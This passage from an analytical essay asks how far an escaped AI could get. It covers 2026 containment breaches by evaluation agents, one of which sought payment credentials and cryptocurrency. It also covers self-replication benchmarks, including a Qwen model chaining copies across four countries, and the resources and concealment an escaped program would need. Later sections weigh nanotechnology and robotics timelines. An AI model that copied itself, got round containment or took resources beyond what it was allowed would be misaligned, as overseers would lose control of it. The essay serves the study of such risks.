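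Both organisations tightened their barriers afterwards. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. AISI now requires a reason for each connection and is building tools to monitor tests as they run. Better engineering would probably stop agents like those of July 2026 from doing the same things again.

It is much less clear that this way of working could contain a superintelligence. The engineers found each fault after an AI had used it, sometimes long after. AISI's alarm went off three days into the activity, and AISI shut everything down within an hour. Anthropic needed about seven months to find the January break-in. These delays did little damage because the agents were only trying to finish a test, and their operators could still switch them off. For post-seed containment, builders would have to find the faults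 before the AI did, and nothing in the 2026 record suggests they can do so reliably.

### What a program needs outside

None of these agents had fully escaped. The models still ran on computers their developers controlled, so ending a run stopped the agent. To survive on its own, a program would need computers to run on, money or a substitute for it, spare copies, and a way to avoid notice.

An escaped AI could struggle to find computers able to run it. A large language model consists mostly of its weights, a huge file of numbers, and running a capable one takes specialised chips with a lot of memory. Most of the world's laptops and office servers couldn't do it. Copying the model would also take time. Sending a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours, and the owner of the connection might well notice.

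A program could rent suitable machines if it had money. At $3 an hour for one high-end chip, a copy that needed eight chips would cost about $210,000 a year. The Mythos 5 incident included a small, unplanned test of whether an AI could get money. The model needed a phone number to register an email address, and it tried to pay for one by using payment credentials and looking for cryptocurrency, but failed. It then found a free service that worked, though nobody gives away large amounts of computing power so freely.

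Spare copies protect a program against the loss of any one machine. If each copy has an even chance of being shut down in a given month, independently of the rest, the chance of losing all ten copies in the same month is about one in a thousand. But more copies also make discovery more likely. If each has a 1% chance of attracting attention in a given week, the chance that at least one of a hundred copies does so is about 63%. The copies also share the same weights, so finding one could show people what to look for elsewhere.

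### Tests of self-copying

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) split self-copying into four areas: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights, setting the model up on new computers, and staying there. Its main result was that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, with ten attempts at each task, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

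A model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts will succeed at least once in ten tries about half the time. RepliBench tested each skill separately, but a program that had to get through four steps in a row, with a 7% chance at each, would manage it about once in 40,000 attempts unless it could retry the steps that failed.

Air's team at Palisade Research tested the steps in sequence by having an agent break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model onto it and get the copy to answer questions. Claude and GPT models don't have access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download. The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused to take part.

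| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

Refusals matter most for GPT-5.4, which declined in 46 of 82 runs, so it made a working copy in about 15% of the 82. The Qwen models copied themselves, and the best of them, which needed only one high-end chip, succeeded in 33% of the runs it didn't refuse. Developers have since released stronger models, which would probably do better given how fast the scores rose.

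Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave one Qwen model a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the copy in Finland made one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers stopped it there.

The result is impressive, but the conditions were easy. Each server had one simple weakness and no additional defences. The researchers had rented machines with suitable chips and arranged for each copy to find the next target. They also told the model to copy itself, so the test doesn't show whether a model would choose to. In a larger series of runs with another Qwen model, the success rate fell to 9% for the second copy in a chain and 6% for the third.

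Whether a program spreads depends on how many machines each copy can try before someone removes it. At a success rate of 6%, a copy that tries twenty suitable machines makes 1.2 new copies on average, so the population grows, while one that tries ten makes 0.6, so the population dies out. The experiment measured the success rate on easy targets. Nobody knows how many easy targets have the right chips, or how quickly their owners would react.

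There is less evidence about whether an escaped program could survive once people or machines start removing its copies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes one attempt to test this, in which an agent has to keep a service running while an automatic process shuts parts of it down on a schedule to reclaim computing resources. A security team hunting for the agent would instead adapt to what it did.

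### Other people's electricity

A program that passed all these tests would still run on machines in buildings that people own, and someone would have to replace failed disks and power supplies, repair the cooling, and keep the network connected. If 5% of the program's machines broke down each year and nobody repaired them, half would be out of service in under fourteen years. The electricity would probably fail much sooner, because power stations and grids need staff and fuel, and a data centre's backup generators usually have enough fuel for a few days at most.

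A program that steals computing time instead of renting it avoids the bill, but it still has this dependence on people. Spreading to more countries makes it less dependent on any one company or power grid, so it could survive losing its machines in Finland if it still had a copy in India. That copy would still need local technicians and power workers to keep doing their jobs, whether or not they knew about the program.

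## How far an AI could get by thinking, without experiments

An escaped AI with enough computers could keep thinking without a laboratory, but how much it needed one would depend on how much it could work out from what people had already published. If it could design a machine that worked the first time, somebody would have to build the machine only once, but if it had to test hundreds of versions, it would spend most of its time waiting for results, however fast it thought.

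### A message from the stars

Yudkowsky's best-known argument for the power of thinking is a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one each second. Each becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, so people treat the changes as a string of ones and zeros. The stars stop changing after about a month and a half, when people have 4,194,304 bits, roughly half a megabyte.

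The bits fall into groups of 32, and the string roughly repeats itself every 512 groups, which suggests that it encodes the rows of a picture. After years of work, the leading theory is that the picture shows objects in five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives ten years after the first, in which some of the objects have moved. The third shows how their motion is changing, which forces physicists to revise their equations. The next four pictures contain few surprises.

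The senders turn out to be slow and rather stupid beings who are probably running our universe on a computer. Humanity hides its intelligence, persuades them to give it internet access, and escapes by ordering molecules from their laboratories, much as in the mail-order scenario. The escape takes three of the senders' days, which is half a billion of our years.

The humans in the story stand for a boxed AI, and the moral is that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might favour another theory, but it would be considering this one. He thinks people wrongly assume that they can learn nearly as much from a few bits of data as is theoretically possible.

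The story illustrates how much structure a careful reader might find in half a megabyte. But its humans need more than thought to escape. They read physics papers that report the senders' experiments, and then build their machines in three stages. Because the story is fiction, Yudkowsky could decide that every stage worked.

### When the data fit more than one theory

The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). He granted that an AI could learn an enormous amount from the first few frames, including that the red patch is a solid three-dimensional object and that its speed is changing. But the twenty-first frame adds almost nothing to the first twenty, and none of them shows why the apple falls. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything equally.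 Two falling apples even look like evidence against Newton's theory of gravity, since they drop side by side without moving towards each other.

Apples attract each other, but far too weakly for a webcam to show it. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton. With nothing else acting on them, each would move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is roughly ten times smaller because of an error that doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. To measure this kind of force in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, an extremely sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

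Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, shows why intelligence can't make up for missing data. It gives the odds between theory A and theory B after someone has seen data D:

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = P(A) / P(B) × P(D|A) / P(D|B)

The last ratio compares how strongly the two theories predicted the data. If they predicted it equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A perfect reasoner could still prefer the simpler theory, but it would have had that preference before seeing the apple.

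Suppose that gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre under hypothesis A, and with the cube under hypothesis B. Over a one-metre fall near the ground, the apple's acceleration would grow by about one part in 3.2 million under A and one part in 2.1 million under B. A webcam can't detect either change, so the last ratio is almost exactly 1.

titotal also plays a trick on the reader. The post shows a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and invites people to look for general relativity in them. Both turn out to be computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Einstein's theory of gravity nor Newton's. A mind that confidently found either theory in the pictures would have been wrong about the world they came from.

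Yudkowsky claims only that the AI would think of general relativity, so the reply, which shows that the AI couldn't confirm the theory, doesn't refute him. The difference matters once the AI tries to build something, because a list of a thousand possible theories is a poor basis for a design, even if it includes the right one. An escaped AI could look up the theory of gravity instead of deducing it, but the objection still applies to anything nobody has measured, such as how the parts of a new molecular machine stick to one another.

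### Better use of old data, and better-chosen tests

Kevin Kelly's *Thinkism* (2008) makes a broader case for experiments. Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, uses "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. A computer could simulate a cell much faster than real time, but someone would have to check the simulation against real cells at their normal pace.

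*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, points out that people often have everything they need for a discovery and still miss it. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, yet the first recorded one flew in 1783. The reply also describes an experiment in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a 6-by-7-pixel picture containing about 168 bits.

The balloon is a good example, and it suggests that existing knowledge contains many inventions nobody has noticed. The Napoleon experiment supports a much weaker conclusion, because the participants had seen Napoleon before. The picture only had to remind them of him, and it couldn't have shown them what a stranger looked like. Twenty bits are enough to pick one face out of a million, but only if the viewer already knows all million faces.

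*Think Twice* also lists four ways to get results sooner: run each experiment faster, make it more efficient, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones. Intelligence should help a great deal with choosing. If theory A gives a test a 90% chance of a positive result and theory B gives it 10%, one positive result multiplies the odds in favour of A by nine. If the chances are 60% and 50%, a positive result multiplies the odds by only 1.2, so it takes about twelve in a row to have the same effect. An AI that always found the first kind of test could therefore learn as much from one experiment as a researcher using the second kind would from about twelve. The reply gives a hypothetical case in which ten experiments do the work of a thousand, but it has no evidence for that ratio.

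### Molecular machines on paper

The dispute matters most for nanotechnology, because molecular machines that copied themselves could let an escaped AI do without human workers. In *Molecular Engineering* (1981), Drexler argued that the ability to design proteins would lead to machinery that could position reactive groups of atoms precisely. He later developed this idea into a proposed machine called an assembler, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares to an industrial robot. An assembler would hold molecules in place and control where and when each reaction happened, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules collide at random.

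This is a theoretical case that relies on known physics and the example of living cells. Drexler also argued that designing a protein is a different problem from predicting the shape of a natural one, because a designer can choose a sequence that folds reliably, while someone studying natural proteins has to work with what evolution produced. In a 1988 note, Drexler already reported substantial progress in design compared with prediction.

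*Grey goo is unlikely* quotes the chemist Richard Smalley's objection that placing atoms so precisely would require "something very much like an enzyme". A machine that depended on enzymes might have many of the limits of ordinary biology.

The US National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) examined the problem of errors. A bacterial ribosome, made of about 55 proteins and several pieces of RNA, can assemble itself in a test tube. But simple self-assembly doesn't correct errors, so each extra part makes a fault more likely. If one joint in a thousand goes wrong, about 95% of machines with 55 joints will be perfect, but fewer than one in 20,000 machines with 10,000 joints will be. Cells and factories deal with this by sorting and repairing their parts, but that takes more machinery, which somebody has to design. The council saw no basic physical barrier to shaping matter at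 the scale of atoms. But it concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing would become, and it favoured research that produced experimental demonstrations. In 2015 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, found that experts still disagreed about whether the technology was feasible.

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by titotal, describes the Nanofactory Collaboration, which started in the early 2000s with Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle as its main figures. The group wanted to build machines from diamond-like carbon and have nanofactories on sale by 2030. In one paper, researchers simulated a tool meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. It failed four times out of five with a germanium tip and every time with a silicon tip. A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation.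 Only an experiment could have shown which simulation was right.

Nobody got as far as that experiment. The project's only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got a few poor images of its surface. The microscope's tip was hard to repair, and a good diamond surface took a lot of work to prepare. The team moved to silicon, which is easier to handle, and got a tiny mechanical switch to work. titotal thinks a theorist could easily have missed the trouble with diamond. A superintelligence would miss less than a theorist, but it could hardly have read about a problem that nobody had encountered yet.

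### The dispute over trial and error

Two forum essays generalize from experiences like Moriarty's to argue that an AI could not invent such machines without testing them. *Contra EY* (2022) compares fast and slow inventions. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna made a first batch of vaccine 45 days after getting the Covid virus's sequence. But both companies built on decades of earlier work, including 36 years of research on mRNA vaccines. The Wright brothers, who had much less to build on, took four years to get a plane into the air, and mass production took another 23. The essay predicts that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots for its supplies.

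That figure seems too firm, because inventors in the slow cases spent some of those years looking for money or waiting for other industries to develop, and an AI starting today would already have those industries. Moderna's 45 days are as informative as the 36 years before them, because they show how quickly an invention can follow once researchers have answered the hard questions through experiments.

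*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* (2023) explains why molecular machines would be among the slow cases. An experienced engineer can often design a circuit board that works first time, because the chips' makers have measured how each one behaves. Nobody has such measurements for the parts of a nanomachine. Someone has to make the parts and measure them, and experiments on other subjects won't supply the figures.

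The AI could not simulate the parts exactly, even though physicists know the equations that govern atoms. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them. Describing all 28 on a grid with just ten points in each direction takes 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists therefore use approximations. The computing time for one of the more accurate kinds grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of electrons. If a calculation for 100 electrons takes 100 minutes, one for 1,000 takes about two years and one for 10,000 takes 19,000 years. Even a small protein has several thousand electrons.

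Commenters on the essay replied that nobody needs to simulate a whole machine in this detail. Engineers model one transistor closely, then treat it as a simple part in a much larger circuit. An AI could do the same with molecular parts and check its methods against published measurements, such as how water responds to heating. It could also choose designs that work even if its figures are somewhat wrong, as bridge builders do. People also keep finding better algorithms, which might reduce the computing time.

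These are good reasons to expect an AI to need far fewer trials than human inventors do, but weaker reasons to expect it to need none, because it can use this method only once it knows the basic parts well. Another commenter described a vicious circle in which an escaped AI might need enormous computing power to get nanotechnology, but would have limited computing power until it had nanotechnology.

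Yudkowsky, in his reply, mostly attacked the record of such arguments. People had told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence couldn't solve protein folding, and DeepMind's AlphaFold, a far weaker system, then mostly did. This is a fair warning against calling something impossible. (*Contra EY* itself lists limits of AlphaFold that have since dated, such as its inability to handle several proteins together, which a 2024 version can do.)

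AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century. Its success suggests that a computer can replace a vast number of further experiments once people have done enough of the right kind. Nobody has begun collecting such data for molecular machines of the kind Drexler proposed.

### The immortal in the cave

In another online exchange, a sceptic and an opponent argued about an immortal prehistoric man who sits in a cave for a million years, thinking with nothing but his memories. The sceptic, a scientist, said the man couldn't come out with a working blueprint for an atomic bomb. He couldn't work out the periodic table, because he couldn't detect most of the elements with what he has in the cave. His plan might be brilliant but rely on combining two substances that don't exist.

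The opponent agreed about the sealed cave but thought it was the wrong comparison, since an AI would have the internet. The opponent argued that with the internet and a million years, the man could build both a bomb and a nanofactory. The sceptic replied that the bomb would then be no great achievement, because people have already made bombs and written about how they work. Nobody has made a nanofactory, the sceptic argued, so the internet would give the man little help in building one.

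On this view, how much the AI needs a laboratory depends on the subject. It would hardly need one in fields where reasoning can settle the question or where people have already published the measurements.

### From proofs to patients

Mathematics needs no experiments. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An AI cut off from the outside world could have found the same proof. Software needs few outside experiments, because the computer that writes a program can usually test it too.

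Protein design still depends on a laboratory. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models had designed proteins that bound to chosen targets, with some help from specialised biology models. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). That is impressive for models that weren't built for biology, but the models couldn't predict which designs would bind, so people had to make the proteins and test them.

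Many scientists who use AI also report that hypotheses are accumulating faster than they can be tested. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. A much better AI might reduce the backlog by suggesting fewer and better hypotheses.

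| Field | What decides whether a result is right | Rough time for one test |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A computer checks the proof | No experiment needed |
| Software | Someone runs the program | Seconds to hours |
| Protein binding | A laboratory makes the protein and measures it | Days to weeks |
| Computer chips | A factory makes a batch | 14 to 24 weeks |
| Treatments for ageing | Doctors follow patients | Years |

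The figure for chips comes from an engineer's comment quoted in *Contra EY* and covers the time from raw materials to finished products. Self-copying molecular machines are hard to place in the table. Testing one part might take no longer than testing a protein, but nobody knows how many tests the whole machine would require.

### Counting the rounds

OpenAI's result gives a rough idea of how many designs an AI would need to test. Suppose each new design has an 11% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that *n* designs all fail is 0.89^*n*. For a 95% chance of at least one success, this has to fall to 5%, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.89, or about 25.7, which means the AI needs 26 designs. A laboratory can test them side by side in one round.

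Now suppose the AI wants a machine of ten parts and can't design each part until it has measured the one before. It needs ten rounds of 26 designs, or 260 in all. Each round still has about a 5% chance of producing nothing useful, so the AI has only about a 61% chance of getting through all ten without repeating one. To raise that to 95%, it would have to test 46 designs in each round.

| Chance that a design works | Designs per round for a 95% chance of finishing in ten rounds | Chance that ten untested designs all work |
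|---|---|---|
| 11% | 46 | About 1 in 4 billion |
| 50% | 8 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | 3 | 35% |
| 99.5% | 1 | 95% |

As the AI gets better at design, it needs fewer designs in each round but still needs ten rounds. It can build the whole machine at once and expect it to work only when its predictions are almost perfect. Ten rounds at three days each would take a month, though the mail-order scenario allowed for only two rounds. A hundred rounds at the same pace would take ten months, and a hundred rounds of making chips would take decades.

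An AI with plenty of laboratory space could save a round of testing by trying 46 second parts on each of its 46 candidate first parts. That takes 2,116 tests instead of 92, and doing the same for three parts takes more than 97,000. The assumption that designs fail independently also favors the AI, since all the designs for a difficult part may fail for the same reason. The 11% success rate is for simple binding and is probably too high for the first parts of a programmable machine.

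Automated laboratories make it easier to run many tests in each round. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to a robotic laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells and cut the cost of production by 40%. The work took six rounds of about 6,000 mixtures each, more than a human team could easily mix by hand. GPT-5 still had to wait for each round's results before it could plan the next.

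An automated laboratory can also misidentify what it has made. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted, in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. Many of the errors came from the automatic analysis of X-ray measurements, which a better AI could improve. An AI that relied on such results without checking them would have planned its next experiments around materials it didn't have.

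### Putting a time on named technologies

In the comments on titotal's history of nanotechnology, two informed people disagreed widely about how fast superintelligent AI could advance the field. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, asked whether a million superintelligences could invent a powerful nanofactory within a few years. He expected them to have plenty of clever ideas but was unsure whether the need for experiments or computing power would hold them back. He put the chance of success at about 50%.

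titotal guessed that they would fail, and that an AI working in secret would be held up mainly by experiments. Yet both put the chance that some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria is possible at 95% or more. Their dispute was almost entirely about time, and each said that the numbers were guesses.

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, suggests a way to replace guesses like these. Epoch AI thinks people have studied how capable AIs might become but have neglected how hard particular technologies are to build. Researchers would choose a technology and define it exactly, then state their assumptions about the AI, such as how many copies there are, how fast they think and what machines they control. They would then estimate how long those AIs would take to build the technology, or what resources they would need. Epoch AI could think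 of only one public example, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks.

Epoch AI argues that people can sometimes predict inventions without experiments. It cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples and that the failures might look much worse. The method is also limited, since Tsiolkovsky's equation showed that such rockets were possible but not how many would fail before one worked.

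A second objection is that people can't model a mind much smarter than their own. Epoch AI suggests instead modelling a billion AIs that are each as good as the best human experts. If those AIs could build a nanofactory in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If not, the estimate would still show what the smarter AIs would have to do better.

The ten-part machine above is a toy version of such an estimate. Its result depends mostly on how many parts the AI can't design until it has measured the previous one. Researchers could start estimating that number for a self-copying machine by taking one of Drexler's detailed designs and marking every part whose behaviour nobody has measured.

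## How many people and robots an escaped AI would need

Even if an AI had a design that needed no more testing, people or robots would still have to build it and keep it running. People do most of that work now, so how much an escaped AI would need them depends largely on how soon robots could do it instead.

### What self-sufficiency requires

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI development at METR, proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone than AGI, a term whose definition people keep loosening. She means a set of AIs, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. An AI that killed everyone before reaching this point would not survive either.

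To keep running, the AIs would first need robots to maintain the power stations, the grid and the data centers, and to replace whatever wore out. The AIs could at first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware, but those savings would run out. They would then need robots to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, build new data centers and power plants, and make more robots. Over the longer run, the AIs would also need substitutes for scarce materials and protection against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

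The milestone depends on what people have installed as well as on what AIs can do. An AI might know how to run every power station and still lose power within days if the stations needed human operators when people died. Cotra doubts that automation would lag behind AIs' abilities by more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers would hurry to automate their own work. She also points out that AIs could control the world while still relying on people for important physical jobs, so precautions shouldn't wait until AIs are self-sufficient.

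### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed with her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within twenty years and a 10 to 20% chance of never happening.

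Lee's pessimism comes from reporting on robots. Six years earlier, he had visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, which are wheeled boxes that carry lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that repairs and thin profits held them back. Once there is a fully capable prototype of a humanoid robot, he expects it to take another ten to twenty years to produce 100 million or more cheap, repairable ones.

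Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time, while AIs become much more intelligent. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, she said that in the early 2030s AIs would probably outdo the best human experts at anything done through a computer. Those AIs could use human labour to build robots, and within perhaps a year or two the robots could take over from people in making more chips and robots.

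Starship's delivery robots are weak evidence against this, because delivering lunch earns far less than making AI chips. They are better evidence about the cost of upkeep, which robots need whatever work they do.

The two also disagree about why today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Cotra mostly blames the AI that controls them. Lee points to the human hand, which has a vast number of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object with just the right force. Clara Collier, who chaired the conversation, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that nobody has sensors that can record what a hand feels, so robots have no such data to learn from. Others reply that robots can use different senses, as self-driving cars use lidar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

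The historical evidence supports Cotra here. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with a hook made of two rigid fingers. Evidently, a capable mind can do a lot even with crude hands. Lee himself thinks that plenty of cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs, even if people had to fit machines with bigger knobs.

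His worry about what workers know is harder to answer. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AIs on this knowledge, because automating such jobs is profitable, and that a very intelligent AI could work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error.

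The first reply works only if the training happens while the workers are still there to learn from. An AI that escaped before that training would have to keep the workers or learn their jobs by trial and error, which is slow in a chip factory. If a batch takes 14 to 24 weeks, an AI that needs the result of one attempt before starting the next gets two or three attempts a year.

Cotra also thinks AIs might skip humanoid robots and instead direct people and machines in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it might take decades. He compares it to building a bird, since engineers can make an airliner but still can't make a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch.

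### Ten doublings and a broken elbow

Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. If factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year, roughly the present scale, and double their output every year, they will make 10.24 million a year after ten doublings. About 20 million robots will then be at work if none has worn out.

The timeline depends heavily on how fast the number of robots doubles. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), the world's stock of robots of all kinds last took six years to double. At that rate, ten doublings would take sixty years. Forethought tentatively estimates that the stock could double in about a year once AIs supplied cheap, abundant mental labour for running the factories. Expecting that labour soon leads to a forecast near Cotra's, while extrapolating from the past leads to one near Lee's.

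All this assumes that robots last. Lee describes one that works for a week before a motor in its elbow fails and it has to go back to the factory. The table shows what would happen if owners scrapped each robot when it broke.

| How long each robot lasts | Robots at work when output reaches 10.24 million a year | Yearly output needed to keep ten million at work |
|---|---|---|
| One week | About 200,000 | 520 million |
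| Six weeks | About 1.2 million | 87 million |
| One year | About 10 million | 10 million |
| Five years | About 20 million | 2 million |

With robots that last a week, getting ten million to work at once would take nearly sixteen doublings instead of ten. But robots that short-lived couldn't keep up the doubling by themselves. Binder considers a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour. It pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working day and night. If its price is a fair measure of the work that goes into making it, a robot that lasts one week does only a sixth of the work needed to replace it. A population of such robots would shrink unless people kept adding labour. To double without that help, the robots would have to last about twelve weeks.

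If a $500 repair gets the robot working again, it can break down every week and still be well worth having, because it does about $5,000 worth of work in that time. But for the AI to be self-sufficient, another robot has to open the elbow and change the motor, so the quality of robots' hands matters after all.

### Robots in November 2026

Cotra and Lee agreed on what they would watch over the next few years, including the number, abilities and cost of humanoid robots. Robots' abilities have improved quickly since then. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) follows five sets of tests. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and reached 43% three months later. Playground still finds that robots are slow and that most tasks on real robots are unsolved.

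The evidence closest to real factory work comes from Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, which the company released on 10 November. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot took metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with 96% success. DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. At 96%, a robot that attempted the job 500 times a day would fail 20 times, and somebody would have to sort out each failure. That fits Lee's prediction that people will go on doing the last few per cent of most jobs.

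DeepMind's laboratory results varied more by task. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the success rate for closing a toolbox was 93%, up from 0% for an earlier model, but the rate for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan was only 52%.

General-purpose language models can now also control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model had five practice attempts at a task, kept its notes, and then made ten scored attempts in rooms it hadn't seen. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded in every scored attempt at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing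 machine.

Some of these failures look like failures of the brain, as Cotra supposed. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports another simulated test, in which a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When the testers told it to use the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands, so the body was capable of the task.

Speed is another problem. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reported that an earlier version of Astra paused for seconds at a time between movements. That version was also far too large to run on board a robot. A robot controlled from a distant data centre stops if it loses its connection, unless it also has a smaller model on board.

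These results should bring a sceptic somewhat closer to Cotra's view of how fast robots' brains are improving. They hardly address Lee's other objection, because simulated joints don't wear out and DeepMind hasn't said how often the real robots needed repair. Politics could also disrupt the supply of robots. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, many robot bodies come from China, and the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots.

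### A solar industry that doubles in weeks

If robots could do all the work, their industry could grow only as fast as its slowest part. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, has estimated that pace using US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. He finds that an economy using the same methods, but with machines in place of workers, could double its output about once a year. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and because there is little point in building factories without workers to staff them.

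Energy is one of the slowest parts. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* (2026), also by Binder, examines how quickly a solar industry could produce the energy needed to build another one like it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it takes ten days to produce the energy used to make it. An industry that used all its energy to make more panels could then grow by at most 10% a day, compounded continuously, which means doubling about every seven days. Solar power built with today's methods takes about 1.6 years to produce the energy used to build it.

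Binder gets that down to days mainly by giving up durability. Ordinary panels last 25 years, and most of their mass is there to make them last. His are a plastic film that a machine unrolls across the ground and staples down, with light-catching layers about a thousandth of a millimetre thick in total. They last a year, which is plenty when the industry doubles every few weeks, because each panel only has to last long enough to replace itself.

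A complete system, with batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to make it, so it could double in about a week. Counting the energy needed to build the factories raises this to 13 days, and construction and processing delays raise it to 16. Across his four designs, the result ranges from 9 to 23 days.

The estimate relies on parts that nobody yet makes on a large scale, including the light-catching layers and a battery catalyst that needs to last a year but has so far lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. It also assumes abundant robot labour from the start. Binder expects robots, vehicles and chips to be harder to multiply than panels because their supply chains are longer. So he has good grounds for thinking that energy wouldn't hold a robot economy back for long, but the estimate doesn't show when such an economy will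 exist. According to a forum post introducing Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), his work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is.

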